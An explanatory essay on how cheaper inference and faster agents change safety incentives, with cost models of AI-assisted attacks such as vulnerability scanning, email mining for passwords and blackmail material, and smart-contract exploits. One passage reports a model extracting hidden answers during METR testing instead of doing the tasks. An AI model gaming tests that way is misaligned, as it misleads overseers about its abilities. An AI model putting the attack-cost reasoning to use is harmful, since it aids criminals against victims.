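# How Falling Inference Costs and Faster AI Agents Affect Safety Incentives

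## What it costs to run an AI model, and whose decisions depend on it

Running an AI model at a fixed level of ability gets several times cheaper each year, and AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps) are getting through more work in an hour. Both changes affect safety incentives, the private gains or losses that make someone spend more or less on preventing harm. For example, these incentives influence how long a company tests a model before release and whether a hospital pays for a security check of its software. Cheaper AI makes many precautions cheaper, but it also makes some harm cheaper to cause, since criminals can buy the same models. It may also make competing developers more or less careful. It is therefore not obvious whether the overall effect is good or bad for safety, and much depends on which costs fall, for whom, and by how much.

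### Inference, tokens and agents

A developer trains a model once and then runs it many times. Inference is the running: using the trained model to produce output. The two activities have different economics. A developer can spread the cost of training over every customer it ever serves, whereas it pays for inference again with each use, a point that Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

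Providers price inference in dollars per million tokens. A token is a unit of text, roughly three quarters of a word. Input, the text a customer sends, costs less than output because a model processes the input in a single pass but has to generate its answer one token after another (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. Providers deeply discount text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as standing instructions, because they can store the processed version.

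In November 2026, the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic cost 80 times as much per token as the same companies' cheapest small models. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running record of prices, listed the top models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the small ones at $0.10 and $0.50.

An agent uses tools such as a browser or a command line. It takes a step, reads the result, chooses the next step, and continues until it finishes or gives up. This uses a lot of tokens. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of research on agents, cites a benchmark whose realistic tasks needed an average of a million tokens and 90 tool calls, and ran for hours. At the November prices, without the discount for repeated text, a million tokens cost between 10 and 50 cents on the cheapest models and between $8 and $40 on the most expensive.

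### The provider's cost and the customer's price

The gap between what a provider spends to serve a model (on chips, electricity and engineers) and what it charges depends largely on competition. Anyone with suitable machines can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so several companies often sell access to the same one and undercut each other. Demirer and colleagues found that some open models had more than twenty sellers, and that open models were priced about 90% below closed models with similar benchmark scores. Open models still drew less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, the marketplace they studied, so buyers presumably care about something the benchmarks don't measure.

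*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) treats the price trend of open-weight models as a rough measure of technical savings, because sellers of those models have little room for a markup. It treats any faster fall in the prices of closed models as partly an effect of competition.

A price cut at OpenAI shows how much a model's price can diverge from the cost of running it. In July 2026 the company lowered the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model by 80% and of its mid-sized one by 20%, and kept the price of the largest the same. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits years of efficiency work, but the only saving in serving cost it quantifies is 20%, from rewritten low-level code. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to competition from cheaper open-weight models from China. Nobody outside the company can say how much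 of the 80% cut came from efficiency and how much from competition.

A developer that runs safety tests on its own model pays what the model costs to run, while most attackers and defenders pay the price charged to customers. The exceptions are those who run an open-weight model on their own hardware. A price war therefore makes attack and defence cheaper without lowering the cost of the developer's own tests, and it leaves the developer with less profit to pay for them.

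### The fixed-capability price and the frontier price

"AI is getting cheaper" can mean two things, and many arguments about safety slide from one to the other.

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given level of performance, and it falls fast. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, the first model that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model needs $50,000 to do it. At the fastest rate of decline that Epoch AI considers, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. The price falls because chips improve, smaller models are trained to imitate larger ones, and newer models often need fewer tokens for the same answer. Competition also lowers it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) suggests that companies can briefly charge a premium for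 a new level of ability before rivals catch up.

The frontier price is what it costs to run the most capable model of the day on the hardest task it can do. This price may rise, because by the time the web interface costs $500, the newest models will be able to do something harder, which may cost $50,000 or more. Gundlach and colleagues found in the same data that a given benchmark score got five to ten times cheaper each year, while the cost of running the record-holding model grew three- to eighteenfold. They explain that if inference gets ten times cheaper, but a small improvement in performance takes a hundred times more of it, the best available result costs ten times as much as before.

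The price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. In November 2026, Willison noted, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each sold a small model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for shorter prompts. At similar effort settings, Anthropic's model cost about 25 cents per task on a standard set of tests and Meta's about 12 cents, for nearly the same score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, shows that price trends also depend heavily on the measure used. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the posted price of any given model hardly changed, but the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year because newer models offered more ability for similar money. Zhu's data on the price per completed task were much thinner and did not establish that it fell.

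The argument that cheap AI will let amateurs carry out attacks that once took experts depends on the fixed-capability price, because the attack stays the same while the price of doing it drops. The opposite argument, that only governments and large companies will be able to afford the most dangerous abilities, depends on the frontier price. That argument may well be right for a while, but each new ability starts to get cheaper soon after it arrives, so a high price gives only temporary protection.

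### Developers, attackers and defenders

Developers train models and sell access to them. They gain revenue and a lead over rivals by releasing early. Safety work takes money and time, but skipping it exposes them to lawsuits, lost customers and their own share of any damage.

Attackers use models to steal, extort, spy or sabotage. They gain whatever the attack brings in, and they pay for every attempt, including the ones that fail, and run some risk of arrest. Defenders are everyone with something to protect: a bank, a hospital, a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software. A defender's gain is a loss that never happens, which makes it hard to see and hard to put in a budget. (A large AI company is a developer and a defender at once, since thieves may want its models.)

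None of these people bears all the consequences of what they decide. Economists use the term "externality" for a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. For example, a driver who puts off replacing worn brakes saves money, while other people on the road bear part of the risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) argues that an AI developer that would bear only part of the damage from a dangerous system may move money from safety to performance to get ahead. A defender who secures a computer also protects other people, because an intruder cannot use it to attack them. But the defender isn't paid for that protection, and so tends to buy too little security.

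A second idea from the same literature is the safety tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one. For example, if a roofer puts up scaffolding with guard rails instead of using a ladder, the job costs more and starts a day later, but the customer gets the same roof. A higher tax puts a careful developer at a greater disadvantage to a careless one. But the tax can be small or negative where buyers insist on safety. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they drove well but not safely. In their formal model, cheaper computing can raise or lower safety, depending partly on the size of this tax.

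### What a lower price changes

One rule covers all three groups: an actor does something when its expected gain exceeds its cost. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* applies it to firms, which have reason to adopt an AI system only if the system creates more value than it costs. The expected gain is the chance of success times the value of success. It helps to split the cost in two:

chance of success × value of success > cost of inference + all other costs

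In an invented example, an attempt has a one in a hundred chance of bringing in $1,000, so the expected gain is $10. Inference costs $20 per attempt and everything else costs $4, so nobody makes the attempt. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the total cost falls to $6 and the attempt becomes worthwhile. Another tenfold fall in the cost of inference brings the total to $4.20, which increases the expected profit but changes the decision very little. If everything else had cost $12, the attempt would not have been worthwhile even with free inference.

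For both a fraudster sending messages and a bank checking old programs for flaws, a fall in the price of inference matters most when inference is a large part of the total cost and they were already close to going ahead. Lower prices also change who acts, because small firms can buy checks that only large ones could afford before, and petty criminals can afford to go after victims who were not previously worth the trouble.

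A lower price can raise total spending. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, and economists call this pattern a rebound. Whether spending rises depends on elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) explains that total spending rises if a 1% price cut increases the quantity bought by more than 1%, and falls if the increase is smaller.

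AI spending has gone up. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by analysts at the consultancy Bain that token costs halved over 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. Using 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price means spending about 2.75 times as much. But models also got much better that year, so people would have bought more tokens even at a constant price. Demirer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price, using day-to-day differences between sellers of the same model. They estimated an elasticity just above one, which means a price cut leaves total spending almost unchanged. Some of the response was probably customers switching sellers, which doesn't increase total use. The response could be much larger over several years, as companies build products around cheap models. The evidence that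 use is growing quickly is strong, but so far it only weakly supports falling prices as the sole reason.

### Speed

A faster agent can be cheaper or more expensive to run. OpenAI says its smallest GPT-5.6 model matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task and nearly nine times the speed. The company also sells a fast mode for its largest GPT-5.6 model, which runs up to two and a half times faster at twice the price, with no change in ability.

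The difference matters a lot for safety because speed shortens the time that other people have to respond. Suppose a human intruder needs ten hours to get from a first foothold in a company's network to its customer records, and the security team needs four hours to notice the intruder and shut them out. The team can protect the records. But an agent that does the same work in two hours reaches the records before the team can stop it, even if it costs as much as the human intruder did. Running many agents in parallel completes more separate tasks per hour, but it does not shorten a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the last.

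### Costs that do not fall with inference

Cheaper tokens leave some costs, such as legal risk, largely unchanged. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on how agents change companies, models the cost of giving an agent a task as the cost of computing plus expected liability, which is the chance of a mistake times the damage it would do. Lower token prices reduce only the computing cost, while more reliable agents reduce the liability. Human review still costs wages, and a person approving an agent's work can read only so many pages an hour. Installing patches to fix software flaws still requires testing them on working systems and often switching those systems off for a while. A thief who has broken into a thousand accounts still has to move the money past banks that can freeze it, usually with help from people who want a share.

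## How fast costs are falling and agents are speeding up

The faster inference gets cheaper, the more these other costs matter. Published estimates of the price decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

### The price of a given test score

One way to compare prices at a constant level of ability is to use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Roodman and Bye used five, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, to track the lowest price of reaching a given score over three years. That price fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, a job that costs $1 today would cost 53 cents in three months and 8 cents in a year.

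Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 family could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2026, scored just as well for about $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in under 18 months. At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about fortyfold in that time.

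OpenAI's price cut for Luna probably explains some of the difference. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists Luna's launch price as $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and OpenAI cut that by 80% the same month. At the launch price, $0.0004 buys fewer than 70 output tokens, so the estimate probably uses the lower price. If so, the cut accounts for a factor of five.

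Prices fall fastest for new abilities. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 66% a quarter when that level is first reached, and 32% a quarter two years later. At the initial rate, a job that costs $1,000 when a model first manages it would cost about $340 three months later. The protection that a high price gives therefore shrinks fastest in the first months, when defenders have had little time to prepare.

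Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on the article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues partly answer this by estimating a separate trend for open-weight models, which sell for close to what they cost to run. They collected the lowest posted token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, and estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

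The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. For open-weight models alone, it fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold. Chips of a given performance got about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves a factor of a little over three for everything else, including better training data, more efficient model designs and small models that imitate larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues call this remainder algorithmic progress. It also makes a developer's own tests cheaper, which a price war does not.

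The third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real software repairs and is the closest of the three to what agents do, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Prices fell an estimated 4.7-fold a year, based on 13 data points, with a 90% confidence interval from a rise of nearly 50% to a 32-fold fall.

### Why the estimates differ

The highest figures come from measuring the price per token instead of the price per answer. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price per token for reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. Newer models write more reasoning before they answer, so the price per answer falls more slowly. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the analysis did not account for reasoning models.

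How fast costs fall also depends on the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest range of scores and only a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. The rate also depends on which models are counted. When they included every model instead of only the best deals, the yearly fall on GPQA Diamond dropped from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold, and for open-weight models from 4.6-fold to 1.2-fold. A buyer who doesn't shop around may therefore see little of the reported decline.

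Grouping models by price also gives low estimates of how fast prices are falling. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.1 years (about 1.9-fold a year) among models under $0.50 per million input tokens, and every 1.55 years (about 1.6-fold a year) among those between $0.50 and $5. But this method doesn't hold ability constant, and a model that becomes cheap enough drops out of its price group, which hides some of the fall.

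Du found no steady price decline among models above $5, and new reasoning models kept arriving at high prices. For example, OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens until the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a reasoning model at $0.55. Du takes this as a sign that the premium came from market power rather than the cost of running the models.

Every estimate based on test scores may overstate how much prices have fallen. In its reply to Toby Ord, Epoch AI noted that heavily distilled models (small ones trained to imitate larger ones) seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

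Luna is a cheap model with uneven abilities. Kaliaperumal used OpenAI's own figures to compare it with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's top model from eleven weeks earlier. Luna launched at a fifth of GPT-5.5's token price and did better on 7 of 10 tests of agentic and professional work. It would be good value for many office tasks. But it scored 41% on a test of recalling details from very long texts, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5, so it would be a poor choice for tracing a flaw through a very large program.

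Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, includes a November 2026 test of six models on ordinary tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of ability.

A yearly fall of five- to thirteenfold is therefore a reasonable estimate for short tasks with a clear right answer. Long agentic work is probably getting cheaper too, but the rate is much less certain. Brittleness also affects some buyers more than others. A fraudster who sends a million messages loses little when a cheap model botches half of them, while a hospital that relies on the same model to check its software could lose a lot. A price fall that comes mostly from brittle models would help people who can tolerate failures, many of whom are attackers.

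### The dispute over frontier costs

The dispute over rising frontier prices depends on a measure called the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by how long tasks take human experts. METR gives each agent a set of software tasks and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. An agent with a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours has a time horizon of two hours.

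Agents' time horizons have grown exponentially for years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord asked whether the cost of a task at the horizon was growing even faster. If horizons and this cost both triple in a year, agents stay as cheap relative to people as before. If the cost rises tenfold while horizons triple, the newest agents become less economical, and Ord suggests they would then resemble Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible more than what is practical.

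Ord compared models by dividing the cost of a task at a model's horizon by the length of the horizon in human hours. The data came from a METR chart of how each model's horizon grew with its budget. Every model eventually hit diminishing returns. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, about the same as a human software engineer. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at its longest horizon and still failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would fall further and further behind the horizon trend.

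Ord acknowledged that the chart covered few models, all from 2025 or earlier, and that METR had estimated the prices of the expensive OpenAI models from those of the older o1. He thought the true figures could be several times lower.

A more basic objection is that the chart shows the most an agent was allowed to spend on any task, and most tasks cost far less. Suppose an agent with a $10 limit solves one-hour tasks for $1 each and a few four-hour tasks for $9 each. If the four-hour successes raise its horizon to 1.5 hours, Ord's method divides $10 by 1.5 and gets nearly $7 an hour, although typical tasks near the horizon cost about $1 an hour.

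One way to avoid this is to cap spending relative to human pay and count only the tasks that an agent completes within the cap. On METR's public data, the horizon still doubles about every three months under a cap of one thirty-second of the human cost, almost as fast as with no cap. This calculation has its own bias, because the long tasks that agents complete may be unusually cheap. But if higher spending had driven most of the progress, such a tight cap should have slowed it a lot.

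Epoch AI's reply addressed how long high costs last. Ord's data included only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it could not show how much cheaper the same ability became afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold over eight months, or about fivefold a year.

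For ordinary tasks near a model's horizon, the replies seem stronger than Ord's argument. Ord is still right that getting the best possible result from a new model can be very expensive, and Gundlach and colleagues found that record scores are also getting more expensive. But at the rates above, the price of achieving the same result falls by a factor of five or more each year.

### The computers that agents work on

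An agent that writes software also needs somewhere to run it. Companies usually rent a sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent can edit files and run programs without touching anything else. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of renting sandboxes with the cost of tokens.

Among models that scored at least 50% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the cheapest one released in November 2025 cost $4.50 per million tokens at October 2026 prices. The cheapest one released eight months later, in July 2026, cost 11 cents, a fortyfold difference. Cloud computing prices hardly changed over the past year.

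The first four models in this table each set a new lowest price on the list. The fifth came out a month later at almost the same price as the fourth:

| Model | Released | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Price per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 73.9% | $4.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 53.9% | $1.13 |
| MiMo V2.5 | April 2026 | 60.7% | $0.18 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | July 2026 | 50.2% | $0.11 |
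| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 84.3% | $0.12 |

(The prices assume three input tokens for every output token.)

The fortyfold figure is roughly supported by GLM-5.3-Flash, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in late August and which beat the score of Gemini 3 Pro, the November model, at about one thirty-eighth of the price. The original comparison could have exaggerated the drop, because the November model scored far above the threshold and the July model barely cleared it. The new comparison is still rough because the scores come from different testers. The prices are also per token, and a cheap model may need more tokens to finish a task.

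Li and colleagues then measured the total cost of running agents on a harder version of the test, with the models at their highest effort setting. Sandboxes made up 16% of the cost with GPT-6 Sol, 34% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74% with the small GPT-6 Luna. If tokens became ten times cheaper, an agent running on GPT-6 Sol would cost about a quarter as much. A GPT-6 Luna agent would still cost more than three-quarters as much, and even if tokens were free, its cost would fall by only 26%.

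Sandbox costs can fall too. A sandbox mostly sits idle while the agent waits for the model, and Li and colleagues built a system that lends this idle capacity to other agents. It handled between 3.8 and 10 times as much work on the same machines as a system that reserves a fixed share for each agent, with little loss of accuracy in timing programs. Providers could save this much only once, though, because fully used machines have no idle capacity left to lend.

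This floor matters most for work that involves running a lot of software, such as testing a patch or checking whether an attack on a program works. An agent that writes fraudulent emails hardly needs a sandbox, so its costs can keep falling with the price of tokens. In this respect at least, cheaper inference lowers the cost of fraud more than the cost of software repair.

### Which kinds of speed save time

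An agent's working time consists mainly of the time the model spends producing text and the time its programs take to run. Faster output shortens only the first. Suppose a job takes ten hours, six for the model and four for the programs. A fast mode like OpenAI's, which runs at two and a half times the usual speed, would cut the model's six hours to 2.4 and the whole job to 6.4.

The doubled token price may matter less than it seems, because the customer also rents the sandbox for less time. If the sandbox made up three-quarters of the original cost, the faster job would cost about the same in total. Paying for speed makes the most sense in a race, such as the one between an intruder inside a company's network and the team trying to shut them out.

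There are few good figures on how long agents take. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps. For example, an agent may write in one go a program that a person would often write in many small revisions. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary too much with the provider and the setup.

Running many agents at once helps most with independent tasks, because it doesn't shorten a chain of steps that depend on each other. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which a thousand agents could work on at the same time. An attacker who tries the same attack on a thousand companies therefore gains far more from parallel agents than one who has to work through a single well-defended network. Defenders gain in the same way when they scan a thousand programs for flaws.

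Some products use parallel agents to get better results, not faster ones. Kaliaperumal reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's largest GPT-5.6 model, scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by itself and 91.9% in a mode that hands parts of the job to several agents. Those figures don't show whether the multi-agent mode finished sooner.

METR's testing shows how people and equipment can slow down fast agents. METR runs about a thousand attempts per model, which should take about a day. In practice, it takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks down and staff have to check suspicious results by hand.

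The supply of chips limits how many agents can run. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand appeared to be growing much faster still. If that continues, providers may have less reason to cut prices.

### Longer tasks

An agent's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can handle, not how fast it works, but a longer horizon can still save a lot of time. An agent that can manage only an hour's worth of human work has to stop and wait for someone to check the result and set the next task, while one that can manage a day's worth may keep working overnight.

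*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

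Cheating can make an agent's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden answers instead of doing the work. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40, when those attempts were counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes.

Another problem is that few people have done the long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. The trend is therefore much better established than any single model's horizon. However, the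 reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would also distort the trend.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

While an ability exists only in closed models, their developers can refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. They can also give selected defenders early access. Much of this control ends when an open-weight model gains the same ability, because users can remove its guardrails.

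Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The gap was about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer gaps for some skills, including six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly. The British government's AI safety institute found a similar gap of four to seven months for cyber abilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

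The general figure may be too low because public benchmarks can overstate the abilities of open-weight models, for the same reason that they overstate those of distilled models. The cyber estimates are more relevant to attacks, and two organisations reached similar results, so half a year is a reasonable working figure for cyber capabilities.

Prices keep falling during the delay. If a task costs $1,000 when a closed model first manages it, and the price drops by 66% a quarter, it costs about $120 six months later. So the ability becomes cheap at about the same time as developers lose control over who uses it. Defenders benefit from the delay only if they use those six months to find and fix their weak points, when the work is most expensive.

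Most people can't run the largest open-weight models on their own computers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, solved 93% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, against 97% for the best closed model. But it has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most people who want to use it will have to rent it from a provider, which could refuse them. That obstacle doesn't last long. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models had a year or less before.

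## Which attacks become profitable when running a model is cheap

Most cybercriminals are after money, so the rule that the expected gain must exceed the cost applies to them too. For an attack that someone repeats many times, the cost includes a share of the fixed costs:

chance of success × value taken > cost per attempt + (fixed costs ÷ number of attempts)

Fixed costs are whatever the attacker pays only once, such as the time it takes to build a tool or find a flaw.

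Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of stealing $200, so each attempt brings in $2 on average. If inference costs $5 per attempt, the attacker loses $3 per attempt on average. If inference gets 13 times cheaper, an attempt costs about $0.38 and the attacker makes about $1.62 on average, before fixed costs.

But criminals also have costs that cheaper inference doesn't reduce. Suppose money launderers keep 40% of the proceeds, so an attempt is worth only $1.20 to the attacker. Each attempt also takes 60 cents of labor and carries a one in 100,000 chance of an arrest that the attacker would pay $50,000 to avoid, which adds another 50 cents. With inference at $0.38, the total cost is $1.48, and the attack still loses money. Inference would have to drop below 10 cents, a fiftyfold fall from the original $5, before the attack became profitable, and even free inference would leave a profit of only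 10 cents per attempt.

However, automation can reduce attackers' labour costs and their risk of arrest. Agents do part of the work, and they don't need a building full of staff that police can raid. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who runs an open-weight model locally leaves no record with a provider, which makes attackers harder to identify. The risk of arrest is already tiny for some crimes. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance scams.

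### More attempts, more attackers and different victims

When inference gets cheaper, existing attackers can profitably attack less valuable targets. If an attempt costs $5, they skip anyone whose expected payoff is below $5, but many of those people become worth attacking when the cost falls to $0.38.

New attackers also enter, partly because fixed costs fall. In the example above, someone who makes $1.62 per attempt needs about 6,200 attempts to recover $10,000 spent building a tool. If a coding agent could build the same tool for $1,000, about 620 attempts would be enough, so criminals who operate on a much smaller scale could carry out the attack profitably.

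The third change is in who gets attacked. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers have had to choose between putting a lot of work into one rich target, such as a bank, and running the same crude attack on millions of people. Software with few users was relatively safe because finding a flaw in it cost more than exploiting the flaw would earn. For much the same reason, ordinary people rarely faced tailored attacks.

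To see whether language models could change this, Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported possible flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, of which three were severe. The scan cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw.

They concluded that this would probably not be profitable yet. Companies with millions of users pay an average of only $501 to people who report a similar kind of flaw, and a flaw that affects a few hundred users is worth far less to a thief. But if inference gets five to thirteen times cheaper each year, the $270 scan would cost between $21 and $54 a year later. Most of the remaining cost would then come from checking the reports, which the scan price doesn't include. At ten minutes per report, checking 54 reports would take nine hours of skilled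 work. Carlini and colleagues expect models to take over this step too.

They also looked at what an intruder could do with stolen data, using half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. Cheap models found about twice as many passwords as conventional software and raised fewer false alarms, but they cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the software. A more capable model identified an employee who was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use. Running that model on all 150 employees' emails would have cost several thousand dollars, or very roughly $20 per person. After a year of price falls at the rates above, it would cost between $1.50 and $4 per person. Inference is most of the cost, so falling prices could make this sort of attack common.

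### Estimating the number of attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine the first two effects in a measure called volume uplift:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

For example, if 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year without AI, and 150 groups each make 16 with it, attempts rise from 1,000 to 2,400 a year, a volume uplift of 2.4.

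The researchers modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to espionage by the most capable state agencies. They first estimated how often each attack would happen without AI, using published data and expert review. They then asked how the numbers would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts gave estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used language models to simulate experts' estimates. They drew random values from all these estimates to get a range of outcomes for each attack.

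Volume rose in most scenarios, most of all for phishing and data breaches, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in total harm. The simulated experts said that more attempts would raise the risk of detection and that attackers lacked the infrastructure to make them, which fits the idea that factors other than inference cost limit attacks. In the ransomware scenarios, more attackers went after small companies, while the number going after large ones hardly changed. Attacks on infrastructure such as power grids showed the opposite pattern, so AI doesn't always push attackers towards smaller targets.

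For espionage by top state agencies, the model predicted fewer attacks with the AI of 2025 than without AI. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of such skilled operators. But the drop also seems to be partly a statistical artefact. The model calculates the average number of attacks from a lowest, a most likely and a highest value:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

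Suppose the low, most likely and high estimates without AI are 5, 10 and 100 attacks a year, which gives a weighted average of about 24. If a simulated expert then estimates 8, 12 and 20 for attackers with AI, the weighted average is about 13. The most likely number has gone up, but the average has nearly halved because the expert left out the small chance of a very high number. Murray and colleagues found that the language models often narrowed the ranges in this way. The espionage result is therefore poor evidence that AI reduces spying. State agencies also don't need to make a profit, so cheap inference probably matters less to them.

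The language models' estimates may be too low in general. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and they didn't model how defenders would respond. Their model also depends on what AI can do and has no separate term for its price, so it can't be used to estimate how many extra attacks a price cut would cause.

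### Stealing from smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. They are useful for studying the economics of attacks because researchers can copy a blockchain, let an agent attack the copy, and measure how much it would have stolen.

In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) tested six models on 36 contracts that real attackers had exploited. The cheaper models succeeded in about 15% to 17% of attempts, at one or two cents per attempt. The most expensive, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54%, at an average of $3.59 per attempt. Dividing cost by success rate gives about 10 cents per working exploit for the cheap models and $6.60 for o3-pro. An attacker with plenty of targets might well prefer the cheap models, even though they miss most flaws.

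In practice, attackers don't know in advance which contracts have flaws. Gervais and Zhou assumed that one contract in 1,000 is exploitable, that a scan costs $3, and that an attacker beats a rival to the flaw half the time. The expected gain from a scan is then 0.001 × 0.5 × the value of the exploit, which equals $3 when the exploit is worth $6,000. (A bounty hunter who reports flaws for 10% of their value would need exploits worth $60,000. The contract's owner, who could lose the full amount, faces a different calculation.)

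The $6,000 threshold falls in proportion to the cost of a scan, so at 30 cents per scan it would be $600. But Gervais and Zhou left out the cost of hardware and of people's time checking results. If those came to $1 per scan, the threshold would stay at or above $2,000 even if inference were free. Their formula also assumes that somebody always finds the flaw if there is one. At o3-pro's actual success rate, the $6,000 threshold would rise to between about $7,600 and $11,100, depending on whether the attacker and the rival tend to miss the same flaws.

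Xiao, Killian and colleagues did a more realistic test, and Anthropic published the results in December 2025. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, which cost $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 in total. GPT-5 found two exploitable contracts, or about one in 1,400, which is close to the rate Gervais and Zhou had assumed. The two exploits were worth $3,694 together, so the average profit after paying for the scan was $109 per exploit.

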